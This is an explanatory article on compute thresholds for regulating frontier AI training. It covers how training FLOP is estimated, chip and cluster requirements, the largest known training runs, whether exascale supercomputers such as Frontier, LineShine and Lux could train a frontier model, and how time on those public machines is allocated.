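# Hardware thresholds for frontier AI training and controls on access to computing power

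## What training a large model requires of a computer

Hardware thresholds for artificial intelligence are legal limits set in units of computing: the number of operations in a training run, the speed of a chip, the size of a cluster, or the computing power a customer rents. Governments rely on them because training the most capable AI models occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and few organisations can assemble that many. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for using the amount of computation as a proxy for what a model can do. It correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it at least roughly, and it rises with cost, so the rules fall on the best-funded companies. The study also calls the proxy imperfect,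 because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given result.

Most of the models in question are large language models, which are neural networks that predict the next token in a text. Tokens are chunks of a few characters each, which a program represents as numbers. To make a prediction, the program multiplies these numbers by the model's parameters, a very long list of other numbers. During training, it compares the prediction with the real next token, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nearly all of the work consists of multiplications and additions, so it can be measured by counting these operations.

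### Operations, speed and precision

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. The speed of a chip or machine is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. People easily confuse the two because engineers have long written "FLOPS" for both. A machine that performs 10^15 operations per second for one day completes 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

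Large models are trained on accelerators, processors that carry out many simple calculations side by side. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as the leading families. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip from 2022, has become the standard for comparison, and analysts often express a mixed stock of chips as a number of "H100-equivalents". According to Nvidia's white paper on the design, the server version of the H100 has 528 tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers. Each core completes 512 multiplications and 512 additions per tick of the clock. At 1.83 billion ticks per second, the whole chip reaches about 989 trillion FLOP/s.

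That speed applies to 16-bit numbers. As a rough rule, halving the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number, doubles a chip's throughput, according to Epoch AI. Much scientific simulation needs 64 bits, but AI training needs far fewer. It mostly uses BF16, a 16-bit format that covers the range of a 32-bit number with fewer digits, or the 8-bit format FP8.

| Format | Bits in memory | Peak speed of one H100, trillion FLOP/s |
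|---|---|---|
| FP64 (tensor cores) | 64 | 67 |
| TF32 | 32 | about 495 |
| BF16 or FP16 | 16 | 989 |
| FP8 | 8 | 1,979 |

NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for BF16, twice the value above. The larger figure assumes "structured sparsity", in which software has set half of the parameters to zero in a fixed pattern and the chip skips them. NVIDIA describes this feature as doubling the performance of standard tensor-core operations, but the chip does no extra arithmetic, and an ordinary training run does not benefit. Using the product-page figure to estimate how many chips a run needs therefore gives half the correct number.

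The hardware needed for a given number of operations also depends on their precision. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers are to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that moves from BF16 to FP8 therefore reports the same number of FLOP but needs about half as many chips, if it keeps them equally busy.

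### Six operations per parameter per token

The standard estimate of training compute comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which studied how language models improve with size, data and computation. The estimate uses the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Passing one token forward through the network takes 2N operations, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition.

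The backward pass costs about twice as much, because the program has to compute two things at every layer. It needs to know how the error changes with each parameter, in order to update the parameters. It also needs to know how the error changes with the layer's inputs, in order to carry the correction back to the layer before. Each of these takes a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4N. The total is 6N per token, and for the whole run

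training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, uses the same reasoning. It counts one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, then multiplies the total by three to include the backward pass.

For a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a little above 10^26, one of the two round numbers that lawmakers have favoured; the other is 10^25.

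The rule leaves out attention, the mechanism by which the model relates each token to the tokens before it. The computation attention requires depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for programming, derives this computation as 6 × S × d × L operations per token, where S is the length of the sequence in tokens, d the width of the network (how many numbers represent a token inside it) and L the number of layers. A standard network has about 12 × L × d² parameters, so attention adds a fraction of S / (12d) to the 6N. Suppose the trillion-parameter model has 128 layers and a width of 25,600, which gives almost exactly a trillion parameters. Attention then adds less than 3% on sequences of 8,192 tokens, but about 43% on sequences of 131,072 tokens, where the simple rule is no longer adequate.

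Developers have so far done most of their training on shorter sequences. Erben and colleagues checked the rule against Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 and trained mainly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, with only around 5% of the training on very long ones. The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of 6 or 7%. The gap is wider in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024), where an operation-by-operation count exceeds the rule's estimate by 12% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and by 20% for the 70-billion version. All these differences are within the 30% margin that the European Commission allows in a developer's own estimate.

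Some designs depart from the rule by much more than that. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. The idle parameters require no arithmetic, so N must count only the active ones. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters for each token, its training would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure above, although the machine would still have to store all one trillion. For convolutional image networks, a count based on parameters is too low because these networks apply the same parameters repeatedly across a picture.

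Reinforcement learning complicates the estimate in a different way. Developers use it to produce "reasoning" models. The model writes answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer updates the parameters based on the scores. Writing an answer takes only forward passes, at 2N operations per token, but much of what the model writes may never contribute to an update. Suppose the model writes 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains on the best 10. For each token of answer length, writing takes 200N operations and training takes 60N, for a total of 260N. Applying 6ND only to the text used for training would give 60N, less than a quarter of the actual total. Search makes the undercount worse. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, ran its network many times to evaluate positions before each move that it then learned from.

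For such methods, Erben and colleagues prefer to measure hardware use, which captures every operation whatever its purpose. They found little data on how large these stages have become. When they wrote in 2025, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared details of its training methods or of how it divided its compute.

### From operations to chips and days

Measuring the hardware means multiplying four quantities:

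training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. Language model runs typically reach between 20% and 60%, according to the survey that Erben and colleagues cite. They fall short of peak speed partly because chips have to wait for data from memory and for the results of other steps. During the training of Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, but these failures reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1%. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, however, failures happen about every half hour, so the operator needs software that saves the state of the run and restarts it without losing much progress.

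The formula also gives the number of chips needed for a run of known size. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time requires a sustained 1.16 × 10^19 FLOP/s. One H100 at 40% utilisation delivers 0.4 × 989 trillion, or about 396 trillion FLOP/s, so the run needs roughly 29,000 chips. The trillion-parameter model, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, needs about 35,000 over the same period.

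Utilisation affects this result more than any refinement of the 6ND rule. Training the trillion-parameter model takes 70,000 chips at 20% utilisation but only 23,000 at 60%. A longer training run also needs fewer chips. Over 200 days, 17,500 would be enough, while a single H100 would take about 9,600 years.

Regulators can also work backwards from chip-hours to estimate how much computation a training run used. The European Commission gives the example of an unnamed language model whose developer reported 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. Multiplying that by 3,600 seconds, 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50% gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This method requires a guess about utilisation but no knowledge of the model's design or training data, which is one reason Erben and colleagues recommend it for regulation. Where analysts have applied both methods to the same model and had to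 guess some of the inputs, the results usually agreed and never differed by more than a factor of two.

### Fitting the model into memory

The calculation so far considers only a cluster's total speed, but training also requires enough memory. The chips must hold the model's parameters in memory during training, along with a good deal of additional data about each one, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes.

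The usual estimate of the memory needed for training, 16 bytes per parameter, comes from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing that memory. The parameter itself takes 2 bytes in 16-bit form. Its gradient, the number that shows which way to shift the parameter, takes another 2. The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into updates, uses the remaining 12. For Adam, a widely used optimiser, *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) divides these into 4 bytes for a 32-bit master copy of the parameter and 8 for two other 32-bit numbers. The master copy is needed because single updates are often so small that 16-bit precision would round them to nothing. The other two numbers are running averages of the gradient and of its square, which Adam uses to set the size of each step.

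Even small models need much more memory for training than their parameters alone occupy. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had 1.5 billion parameters, which fill 3 gigabytes. *ZeRO* reports that it could not be trained on a single 32-gigabyte chip with the standard software of the time. Training required 16 bytes per parameter, or 24 gigabytes, which left too little memory for the other data it had to store. At 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes, the full memory of 200 H100s.

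Those 200 chips could hold the model's training state but would take 48 years to finish the run. Meeting the deadline therefore requires many more chips than holding the training state does.

A real run needs more than 200 chips, because the chips must also store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses again. Developers often save memory by discarding activations and recomputing them later. If they recompute everything, the chips perform one more forward pass and do 8N operations per token instead of the 6N that the rule counts. The European Commission lets developers exclude this recomputation from their totals, so a raw log of chip activity can overstate the legally relevant total.

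### Splitting the work

No single chip can hold the model, so the developer has to divide it among many. However the developer divides it, the chips have to exchange data over the links between them, called the interconnect. Inside a server, H100s exchange data over NVLink, which NVIDIA rates at 900 gigabytes per second for each chip. Data leaving the server normally passes through a PCIe connection of 128 gigabytes per second, about a seventh of NVLink's speed, and then over a network such as InfiniBand.

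In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different text. After every step, the groups add up their gradients so that all copies make the same update, an operation called all-reduce. By the formula in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, with K devices and T bytes of data, each device sends and receives 2 × (K − 1)/K × T bytes. As K grows, this approaches twice the size of the data. If each copy of the trillion-parameter model sits on 200 chips, 35,000 chips hold 175 copies. Each chip then has 10 gigabytes of gradients to combine with its counterparts and sends about 20 gigabytes per step.

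The all-reduce has two halves, and developers save memory by updating the parameters between them. In the first half, each device ends up with the finished sum for one slice of the data. In the second, the devices share the finished slices. If each copy of the model updates only its own slice of the parameters before sharing it, it stores the optimiser's 12 bytes per parameter only for that slice. The traffic stays the same, but the optimiser data takes up 12 terabytes across the whole cluster instead of 12 terabytes in each copy.

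This exchange happens once per step, so a developer can make it less frequent by putting more text into each step, but only up to a point. Kaplan and colleagues found a critical batch size beyond which adding tokens to each step wastes computation and saves little time. This size was 1 to 2 million tokens for the largest models they could train, and it grows as a model improves. A developer therefore cannot speed up a run indefinitely by adding copies.

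Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across several chips, which work on the same multiplication for the same token. The chips have to merge their partial results inside every layer, usually twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In the trillion-parameter model, which has a width of 25,600, each merge covers 51,200 bytes per token. Over 128 layers, every chip in a group of eight sends about 46 megabytes per token and receives the same amount. The arithmetic for one token takes eight H100s about 1.9 milliseconds at 40% utilisation. The exchange adds 0.1 milliseconds over NVLink and would add 0.7 at PCIe speed, more than a third of the arithmetic time. Developers therefore generally keep tensor parallelism within a server or another group of chips with equally fast links.

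Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive layers to successive groups of chips. It needs little network capacity, because data crosses each boundary between groups only once in each direction, at 51,200 bytes per token. Its drawback is idle time, since the last group must wait for the first results to arrive. Developers reduce this by cutting each batch into small pieces and sending them through one after another. With p groups and m pieces, a simple schedule leaves every group idle for (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time, which is 19% for 16 groups and 64 pieces. This idle time is one reason utilisation stays far below 100%.

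A large run combines all of these methods, with the heaviest traffic on the shortest links, so it needs adequate speed, memory and interconnect. With these methods, 35,000 chips in scattered offices, joined by ordinary internet connections, could not finish this run in anything like 100 days, even though they have the same total peak speed as 35,000 in one hall.

### What frontier runs use

Developers seldom report how much compute they use to train a model, and those who do often leave out how they calculated it, according to Erben and colleagues. Most available figures are outside estimates, many of them by Epoch AI. Where a developer has disclosed too little for either of the two methods, Epoch AI has inferred the compute of language models from their benchmark scores. These estimates assume the same link between compute and capability that the thresholds rely on, so they overstate the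 compute used for a model that performs well with little training compute.

With that caution, the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list in July 2026 was for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is four times the trillion-parameter example and equivalent to about 146,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation. *Trends in AI*, which Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. One more year at that pace would take the largest known run to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. This is an extrapolation, and the flagship models of late 2026 may use more or less compute.

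Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, by Epoch AI's estimate. Room to lengthen them further is limited, since state-of-the-art runs already last two to four months, and Erben and colleagues think it unlikely that any will ever exceed a year. Further growth has to come from more and faster chips.

The clusters have grown accordingly. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, and xAI's site in Memphis reached 100,000 in July 2024. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on only 2,048 H800s, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market, which Erben and colleagues interpret as clever optimisation rather than a change in the trend. The largest known AI data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2, also in Memphis, and Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If one run could use all of it at 40% utilisation, the trillion-parameter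 model would take a little over two days to train. However, it is uncertain whether anyone can keep so many chips that busy on a single model, and the site is also used for other work.

Power demand grows with the number of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 35,000 of them draw up to about 25 megawatts, before counting cooling, networks and the other parts of the servers. Over 100 days at that rate, the chips alone would use about 59 gigawatt-hours. Newer accelerators draw around 1,000 watts each but perform more computation per watt, and the largest sites are now approaching a gigawatt.

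Cost is harder to estimate because it depends on how the price of the chips is spread over their working life. At the H100's release price of $34,000, according to Epoch AI, 35,000 chips cost $1.2 billion. Leading chips have stayed in use for frontier training for about 3.9 years after their release. If the $1.2 billion is spread evenly over that period, 100 days of use cost about $84 million. A September 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes about half the cost of a large run to chips and the rest to other hardware and energy, which would bring the total to roughly $170 million. That is a little under the "hundreds of millions of dollars" that Epoch AI gave for the most advanced models at the time. Epoch AI has more recently estimated that training costs rise 3.5-fold each year.

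Besides the final training run, developers spend heavily on experiments and on serving customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A company spending this much can pay for many runs of 10^26 FLOP, while a university or small firm could not come close to affording one.

### Where a legal line can go

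Given this arithmetic, lawmakers can set a threshold for the training run, the chip, the cluster or the rented cloud service. A threshold for training runs would count FLOP, a number that the developer knows best and can estimate in advance from N and D. A threshold for chips would use peak speed and precision, which are fixed at the factory before anyone decides what to use the chip for. A threshold for clusters has to account for the number of chips and the links between them, since training a model of this size requires both. For rented services, the cloud company can see how many chips each customer uses and for how long, but usually not what the customer computes.

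## Exascale supercomputers: what they can train and who may use them

Before AI companies built data centres for training, governments owned most of the world's fastest computers and used them for scientific simulation. Several of these machines have tens of thousands of processors in one hall, joined by a fast interconnect, as a large training run requires. A public supercomputer could therefore in principle carry out a run above one of the legal thresholds, but this depends on who may use it, for how long, and how fast it trains, which its official ranking does not show.

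### What the exascale label certifies

An exascale computer performs at least 10^18 operations per second on 64-bit numbers. That speed is one exaflop/s, and a thousandth of it is one petaflop/s. Operators usually demonstrate exascale speed with High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a very large system of linear equations. They run HPL on their own machines and send the scores to TOP500, a project that has ranked the world's fastest computers twice a year since 1993.

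A machine's HPL score is the operation count for a problem with n equations, taken as about (2/3) × n³, divided by the time the machine takes to solve it. The score is therefore a speed that the machine actually reached. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports a score of 2.198 exaflop/s for the current leader, China's LineShine, about 80% of its processors' theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflop/s.

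Chips differ widely in how much faster they run at the lower precision used in AI training. Two machines near the top of the list show how much this matters. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ranks third with 1.353 exaflop/s. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud cluster of H100s, ranks seventh with 0.561, about two-fifths as much.

TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) counts the processing units inside a GPU as cores, so each machine's chip count can be worked out from its core count. Eagle has 1,152 cores per server, which gives 1,800 servers and 14,400 H100s. Frontier has 944 per server, which gives 9,604 servers with eight GPUs each, or 76,832 older, slower GPUs. Multiplying by each chip's 16-bit peak gives 14.2 exaflop/s for Eagle and 14.7 for Frontier, so the two machines have almost the same peak speed for AI training.

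A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, is closer to AI work. The machine solves the same kind of problem but can do most of the arithmetic in lower precision, provided it then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy. LineShine is 3.6 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL, El Capitan in California more than 9 times, and a SoftBank cluster of Nvidia B200 chips 24.4 times. The SoftBank cluster ranked only 21st on the main list in June 2026.

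HPL-MxP is still a test of linear algebra, and a machine's score depends on how well its operators have tuned the program. The test does not include the repeated exchange of gradients and activations that slows training.

HPL also doesn't measure performance on simulations very well, because many of them spend most of their time moving data. A third benchmark, HPCG, reproduces that pattern. LineShine ranks first on HPCG too, but its score of 22 petaflop/s is 1% of its HPL score.

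### The five machines on the list

TOP500 (2026) published its latest list on 16 November 2026. The top ten machines are the same as in June, and five of them are exascale. The table combines their HPL scores and power use from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* with the HPL-MxP scores that TOP500 published in June.

| Machine and country | Main chips | HPL, exaflop/s | HPL-MxP, exaflop/s | Power, megawatts |
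|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | LX2 processors, no accelerators | 2.198 | 7.92 | 42.2 |
| El Capitan, United States | AMD MI300A | 1.809 | 16.7 | 29.7 |
| Frontier, United States | AMD MI250X | 1.353 | 11.4 | 24.6 |
| Aurora, United States | Intel Data Center GPU Max | 1.012 | 11.6 | 38.7 |
| JUPITER Booster, Germany | Nvidia GH200 | 1.000 | 7.92 | 15.8 |

Unlike the other machines, LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, has no accelerators. It uses some 45,000 Chinese-designed processors with 304 cores each. Tom's Hardware attributes its small gain at lower precision largely to this design. When LineShine first appeared in June, experts told The Express Tribune (2026) that the result might be better evidence of Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency than of its position in AI.

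JUPITER, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, only just qualifies as exascale, but it may train models faster than its rank suggests. Its core count implies that it has 23,536 GH200s, each of which combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the H100's generation. If each GH200 has the 16-bit peak of an H100, the total is about 23 exaflop/s, well above Frontier's 14.7. But JUPITER is slower than Frontier on the HPL-MxP benchmark, so only a training test on both machines could settle which trains models faster.

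### Training experiments on Frontier

*Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) reports how fast Frontier trained models with 22 billion, 175 billion and 1 trillion parameters in tests. The largest has the same dimensions as the trillion-parameter model in the previous section, and the paper uses the same example of a full run, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

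Much of the work went into software. The team chose Megatron-DeepSpeed, a program that combines tensor, pipeline and data parallelism but was written for Nvidia chips. They converted the Nvidia-specific code into AMD's equivalent, built some components in advance that the program normally builds while running, and worked with AMD on versions of the supporting libraries.

Each Frontier server, or node, has four MI250X cards, and each card has two processors with 64 gigabytes of memory apiece. Dash and colleagues count each processor as a GPU, with a 16-bit peak of 191.5 trillion FLOP/s. They estimate that the trillion-parameter model needs at least 14 terabytes of memory, a little below the usual estimate of 16. A single copy must therefore be split across at least 219 GPUs, not counting the memory for activations.

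The links between GPUs limit how the model can be divided. The two GPUs on a card exchange data over four links, each carrying 50 gigabytes per second in each direction. Between nodes, each GPU has only 25 gigabytes per second. In a test on a small, 1.4-billion-parameter model, throughput fell steadily as the researchers split each matrix across more of the eight GPUs in a node. They kept this splitting, called tensor parallelism, within one node, as is usual. For pipeline parallelism, they found that the GPUs stayed busy if the number of small pieces in a batch grew with the number of pipeline stages.

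The team used an automated search to choose a combination of settings for the 175-billion-parameter model. It ran trials of at most 20 minutes on up to 16 nodes and used the results to pick the next settings. Many trials failed, mostly because they ran out of memory, but failures became rarer as the search went on. The amount of text that a GPU handled at once had the largest effect on speed, while splitting the optimiser's data across copies of the model had the smallest.

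For the trillion-parameter model, the researchers split each matrix across 8 GPUs and the layers across 64 pipeline stages, so one copy occupied 512 GPUs. They used 16-bit numbers and recomputed activations to save memory.

| Parameters | Speed per GPU, trillion FLOP/s | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 22 billion | 73.5 | 38.38% |
| 175 billion | 69.2 | 36.14% |
| 1 trillion | 61.2 | 31.96% |

These values are within the usual range for language models, though the largest model's value is in the lower half. They are based on the number of operations the hardware performed, which can include recomputation, but Dash and colleagues report that this number is close to what the model requires.

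The team also tested whether the speed per GPU holds up as more GPUs join the run. In a weak-scaling test, where the text per step grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, the trillion-parameter model kept 100% of its speed per GPU from 1,024 to 3,072 GPUs, and the 175-billion-parameter model did the same up to 1,024. In a strong-scaling test, the text per step stays fixed, so each GPU processes less as more are added. Efficiency in this test was about 90% for the smaller model on 1,024 GPUs and 87% for the larger one on 3,072.

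These were throughput tests, and Dash and colleagues state that they did not aim to train the models to completion. They measured the trillion-parameter model's utilisation over just ten iterations. A frontier run takes tens of thousands of iterations over months, during which the operator has to deal with failing chips and unstable training. The largest test also used only 4% of Frontier's GPUs.

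*Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (Xu, Shafi and colleagues, 2025) later compared the data links of a Frontier node with those of a DGX A100, a server with eight Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. The Nvidia server can exchange 200 gigabytes per second with other servers, twice as much as a Frontier node. Its internal links are about three times as fast as those between the two GPUs on a Frontier card.

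This gap slows training most when the parameters are divided among all GPUs, because every GPU must then fetch the parameters it lacks over the network during each step. An existing method, ZeRO++, reduces this traffic by compressing the data and keeping an extra copy of the parameters in each node. Xu and colleagues adapted it to Frontier's layout by dividing the parameters between the two GPUs on each card and the gradients among the eight GPUs in each node, and spreading only the optimiser's data across the whole system. For a model with 20 billion parameters on up to 384 GPUs, their version was 1.71 times as fast per GPU as ZeRO++.

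The result shows that careful placement can recover much of the performance lost to a slow network, but the method cannot be applied directly to a frontier model. A trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes in 16-bit form, and the two GPUs on a card have 128 gigabytes of memory in total. Such a model would therefore still need the tensor and pipeline parallelism that Dash and colleagues used.

### How long a frontier run would take

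If each of Frontier's 76,832 GPUs ran at the 61.2 trillion FLOP/s reached in the test, the machine would sustain about 4.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would take 25.5 million seconds, or about 295 days. Frontier would use around 174 gigawatt-hours in that time if it drew as much power as in its HPL run. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 25 days.

The batch size would make it difficult to maintain that speed across the whole machine. In the weak-scaling tests, each copy of the trillion-parameter model processed 1,600 text samples per step. Frontier has room for 150 copies, so each step would cover 240,000 samples, or about 490 million tokens at Dash and colleagues' example length of 2,048 tokens per sample. The largest batch they knew of for an open-source language model was 16 million tokens. They name poor training results from very large batches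 as a major obstacle to using much of Frontier for one model.

With 8,000 samples per step, each of the 150 copies would receive about 53, too few to fill 64 pipeline stages. The GPUs would be idle 54% of the time (63/(53 + 63), by the formula for a simple pipeline), compared with about 4% in the weak-scaling tests. Utilisation would fall to roughly 15% and the run would take more than 600 days. A better schedule or a different way of dividing the model would recover some of this loss, and developers can use larger batches late in training. The 600-day estimate is therefore pessimistic, while the 295-day estimate is optimistic.

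No comparable training tests exist for LineShine, so this estimate uses its HPL-MxP score. At the full 7.92 exaflop/s, the run would take about 175 days, but real training would almost certainly be slower. Frontier's HPL-MxP score of 11.4 exaflop/s implies 122 days, less than half the 295 days calculated from its training tests. If LineShine lost speed in the same proportion, it would need about 425 days. El Capitan has the best HPL-MxP score and would need 83 days at that speed, or about 200 after the same correction.

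The exascale machines could therefore complete a run slightly above 10^26 FLOP, but most of them would have to do little else for most of a year. A run as large as Grok 4's, estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take Frontier more than three years even at the optimistic speed.

### The move to private data centres

Companies now own far larger machines. Frontier is equivalent to about 14,900 H100s by 16-bit peak speed. Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about a hundred times as many. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, Epoch AI's count for November 2026 is 2,120,369 H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, combined. The largest known AI data centres total 15.8 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI tracks 96 sites.

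| Computer or group | H100-equivalents | Days for 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 14,900 | 295 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 2.3 |
| Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene | 2.12 million | 1.7 |

The two lower rows are based on every chip working on the same model at 40% utilisation, while Frontier's row uses the measured 32%. The last row would also require two sites in different states to work as one computer, and the batch-size limit that constrains Frontier would be more severe at this scale. The figures are best read as a measure of total capacity, enough for many large runs at once.

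The five exascale machines have far less computing power than the AI data centres. Their HPL-MxP scores add up to about 55 exaflop/s, whereas 15.8 million H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of roughly 15,600 exaflop/s. A benchmark score is always lower than a peak, but even if the five machines' combined peak were three times their score, they would have about 1% of the data centres' capacity.

The TOP500 list reflects the change. Only 27 of the 500 systems in November 2026 were new, which TOP500 calls the lowest number on record by a wide margin. A year earlier there were 45, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*. The list's combined HPL speed grew 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s. By contrast, Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold per year.

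ITPro attributes the low turnover to the AI boom, in which the largest cloud companies buy so much memory and other components that everyone else struggles to get them. TOP500 adds that five large US companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate is a year old, and these companies rent much of their hardware to others, including AI developers. But as owners, they decide who can use most of the hardware suitable for frontier training.

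Most of that hardware never appears on the list, since taking part is voluntary and a company gains little from stopping paid work to run HPL. Eagle's score works out to 39 trillion FLOP/s per H100. At that rate, about 26,000 H100s make an exascale machine, and the 100,000 that xAI had in Memphis in July 2024 would have reached 3.9 exaflop/s, more than LineShine scored two years later. This assumes that HPL runs as efficiently on a cluster seven times the size of Eagle, but the margin over LineShine is wide.

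Some public machines are missing as well. According to The Next Platform, the national laboratories in China and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois refuse to submit results. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) said China had several exascale-class systems outside the ranking. LineShine has since joined the ranking, but TOP500 received no report of any other large Chinese system for the November 2026 list. A government that used the list as a register of the world's large computers would therefore miss most private capacity and an unknown share of China's.

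### Who gets time on a public machine

The operators of Frontier and JUPITER award most computing time through competitions like those for research grants, so a researcher cannot simply rent either machine the way a company rents a cloud cluster.

Researchers get time on Frontier and Aurora mainly through INCITE, a programme that the Oak Ridge and Argonne laboratories run together. Applicants submit proposals once a year. Outside scientists judge each proposal's merit, and computing specialists judge whether the software can make good use of such a large machine. In recent years INCITE has allocated up to 60% of the available time, while the Department of Energy and the directors of the two facilities allocate the rest through smaller programmes. Successful applicants pay nothing for the computing, but the work has to be open research with results they intend to publish, and a company that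 wants to keep its results private has to pay.

Time on these machines is measured in node-hours, each the use of one node for one hour. The 295-day run on Frontier would take about 68 million node-hours. The whole machine offers 84 million a year before subtracting maintenance time, and INCITE's 60% share is about 50 million. A frontier training run would therefore need more time than INCITE could give all its Frontier projects in a year. The 10^25 FLOP run would need 5.7 million node-hours, about 7% of the machine's annual total. That is a very large request, but a review panel could in principle approve it.

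El Capitan is a different case, because it serves the US nuclear weapons programme. Outside researchers cannot apply for time on it through INCITE.

JUPITER belongs to EuroHPC, a joint undertaking through which the European Union and participating countries buy and run supercomputers. EuroHPC allocates time by peer review, with separate calls for very large projects, ordinary projects and AI, while Germany allocates part of JUPITER's time itself. The main eligibility requirement is that the applicant's institution has its seat in an EU member state or another country that takes part in the relevant EU programmes. The work must have a civilian purpose. Start-ups and small companies can apply for time to develop AI models, so EuroHPC's machines are open to some commercial training as well as academic research.

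INCITE has no such rule about location and accepts applications from institutions outside the United States. However, the Department of Energy vets each foreign national before a laboratory may open an account for them, and people from countries that the US government lists as state sponsors of terrorism face stricter rules. US law can also treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as an export, even if that person is in the United States, so a project that uses such material may have to exclude some of its own members.

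Peer review gives the operator information that a cloud company usually lacks. Applicants must describe what they want to compute, how much time it will take and who will take part, and the facility can check their use of the machine against that description. Someone who wanted to train a frontier model in secret would have to mislead the reviewers about how they would use an unusually large share of a public machine.

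### Lux and the Genesis Mission

Oak Ridge's newest machine, Lux, departs from this system for half of its computing time. It opened to users in November 2026 as the first large addition to the Department of Energy's computers for the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The mission goes back to an executive order of November 2025, and Lux is one of two machines that AMD is developing with the department under a $1 billion deal (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). The other, Discovery, should arrive in 2028, according to The Vanguard USA. The department's documents describe Lux as an "SI+HPC" system. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for artificial intelligence, and HPC stands for high-performance computing, which here means simulation.

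Lux has more than 4,000 of AMD's MI355X accelerators in over 500 nodes. It entered the TOP500 list in 14th place with 221 petaflop/s on HPL, a sixth of Frontier's speed. It is much closer to Frontier for AI training. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which operates both machines, puts Lux's peak at 20 exaflop/s in the 8-bit format FP8, compared with 14.7 for Frontier at 16 bits. Each Lux accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 56 could hold the 16 terabytes that a trillion-parameter model needs, while Frontier would need 250 of its GPUs.

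OLCF allocates half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours per year to the Genesis Mission. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that the mission's projects on Lux range from nuclear fusion to weather prediction. The Vanguard USA describes the other half as available to AMD, which helped to pay for the machine. OLCF says more specifically that it reserves this half for paid use by public and private partners. AMD will use some of the hours for development and testing and offer others to new partners, whom it will help to adapt their software.

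Paying partners can start in any month and sign up for six months to five years. They can use their hours for anything from single-node jobs to jobs that fill nearly the whole machine. Lux has the same level of security controls as Frontier, which permits export-controlled software and data. OLCF plans to add stricter controls for military technology and health records.

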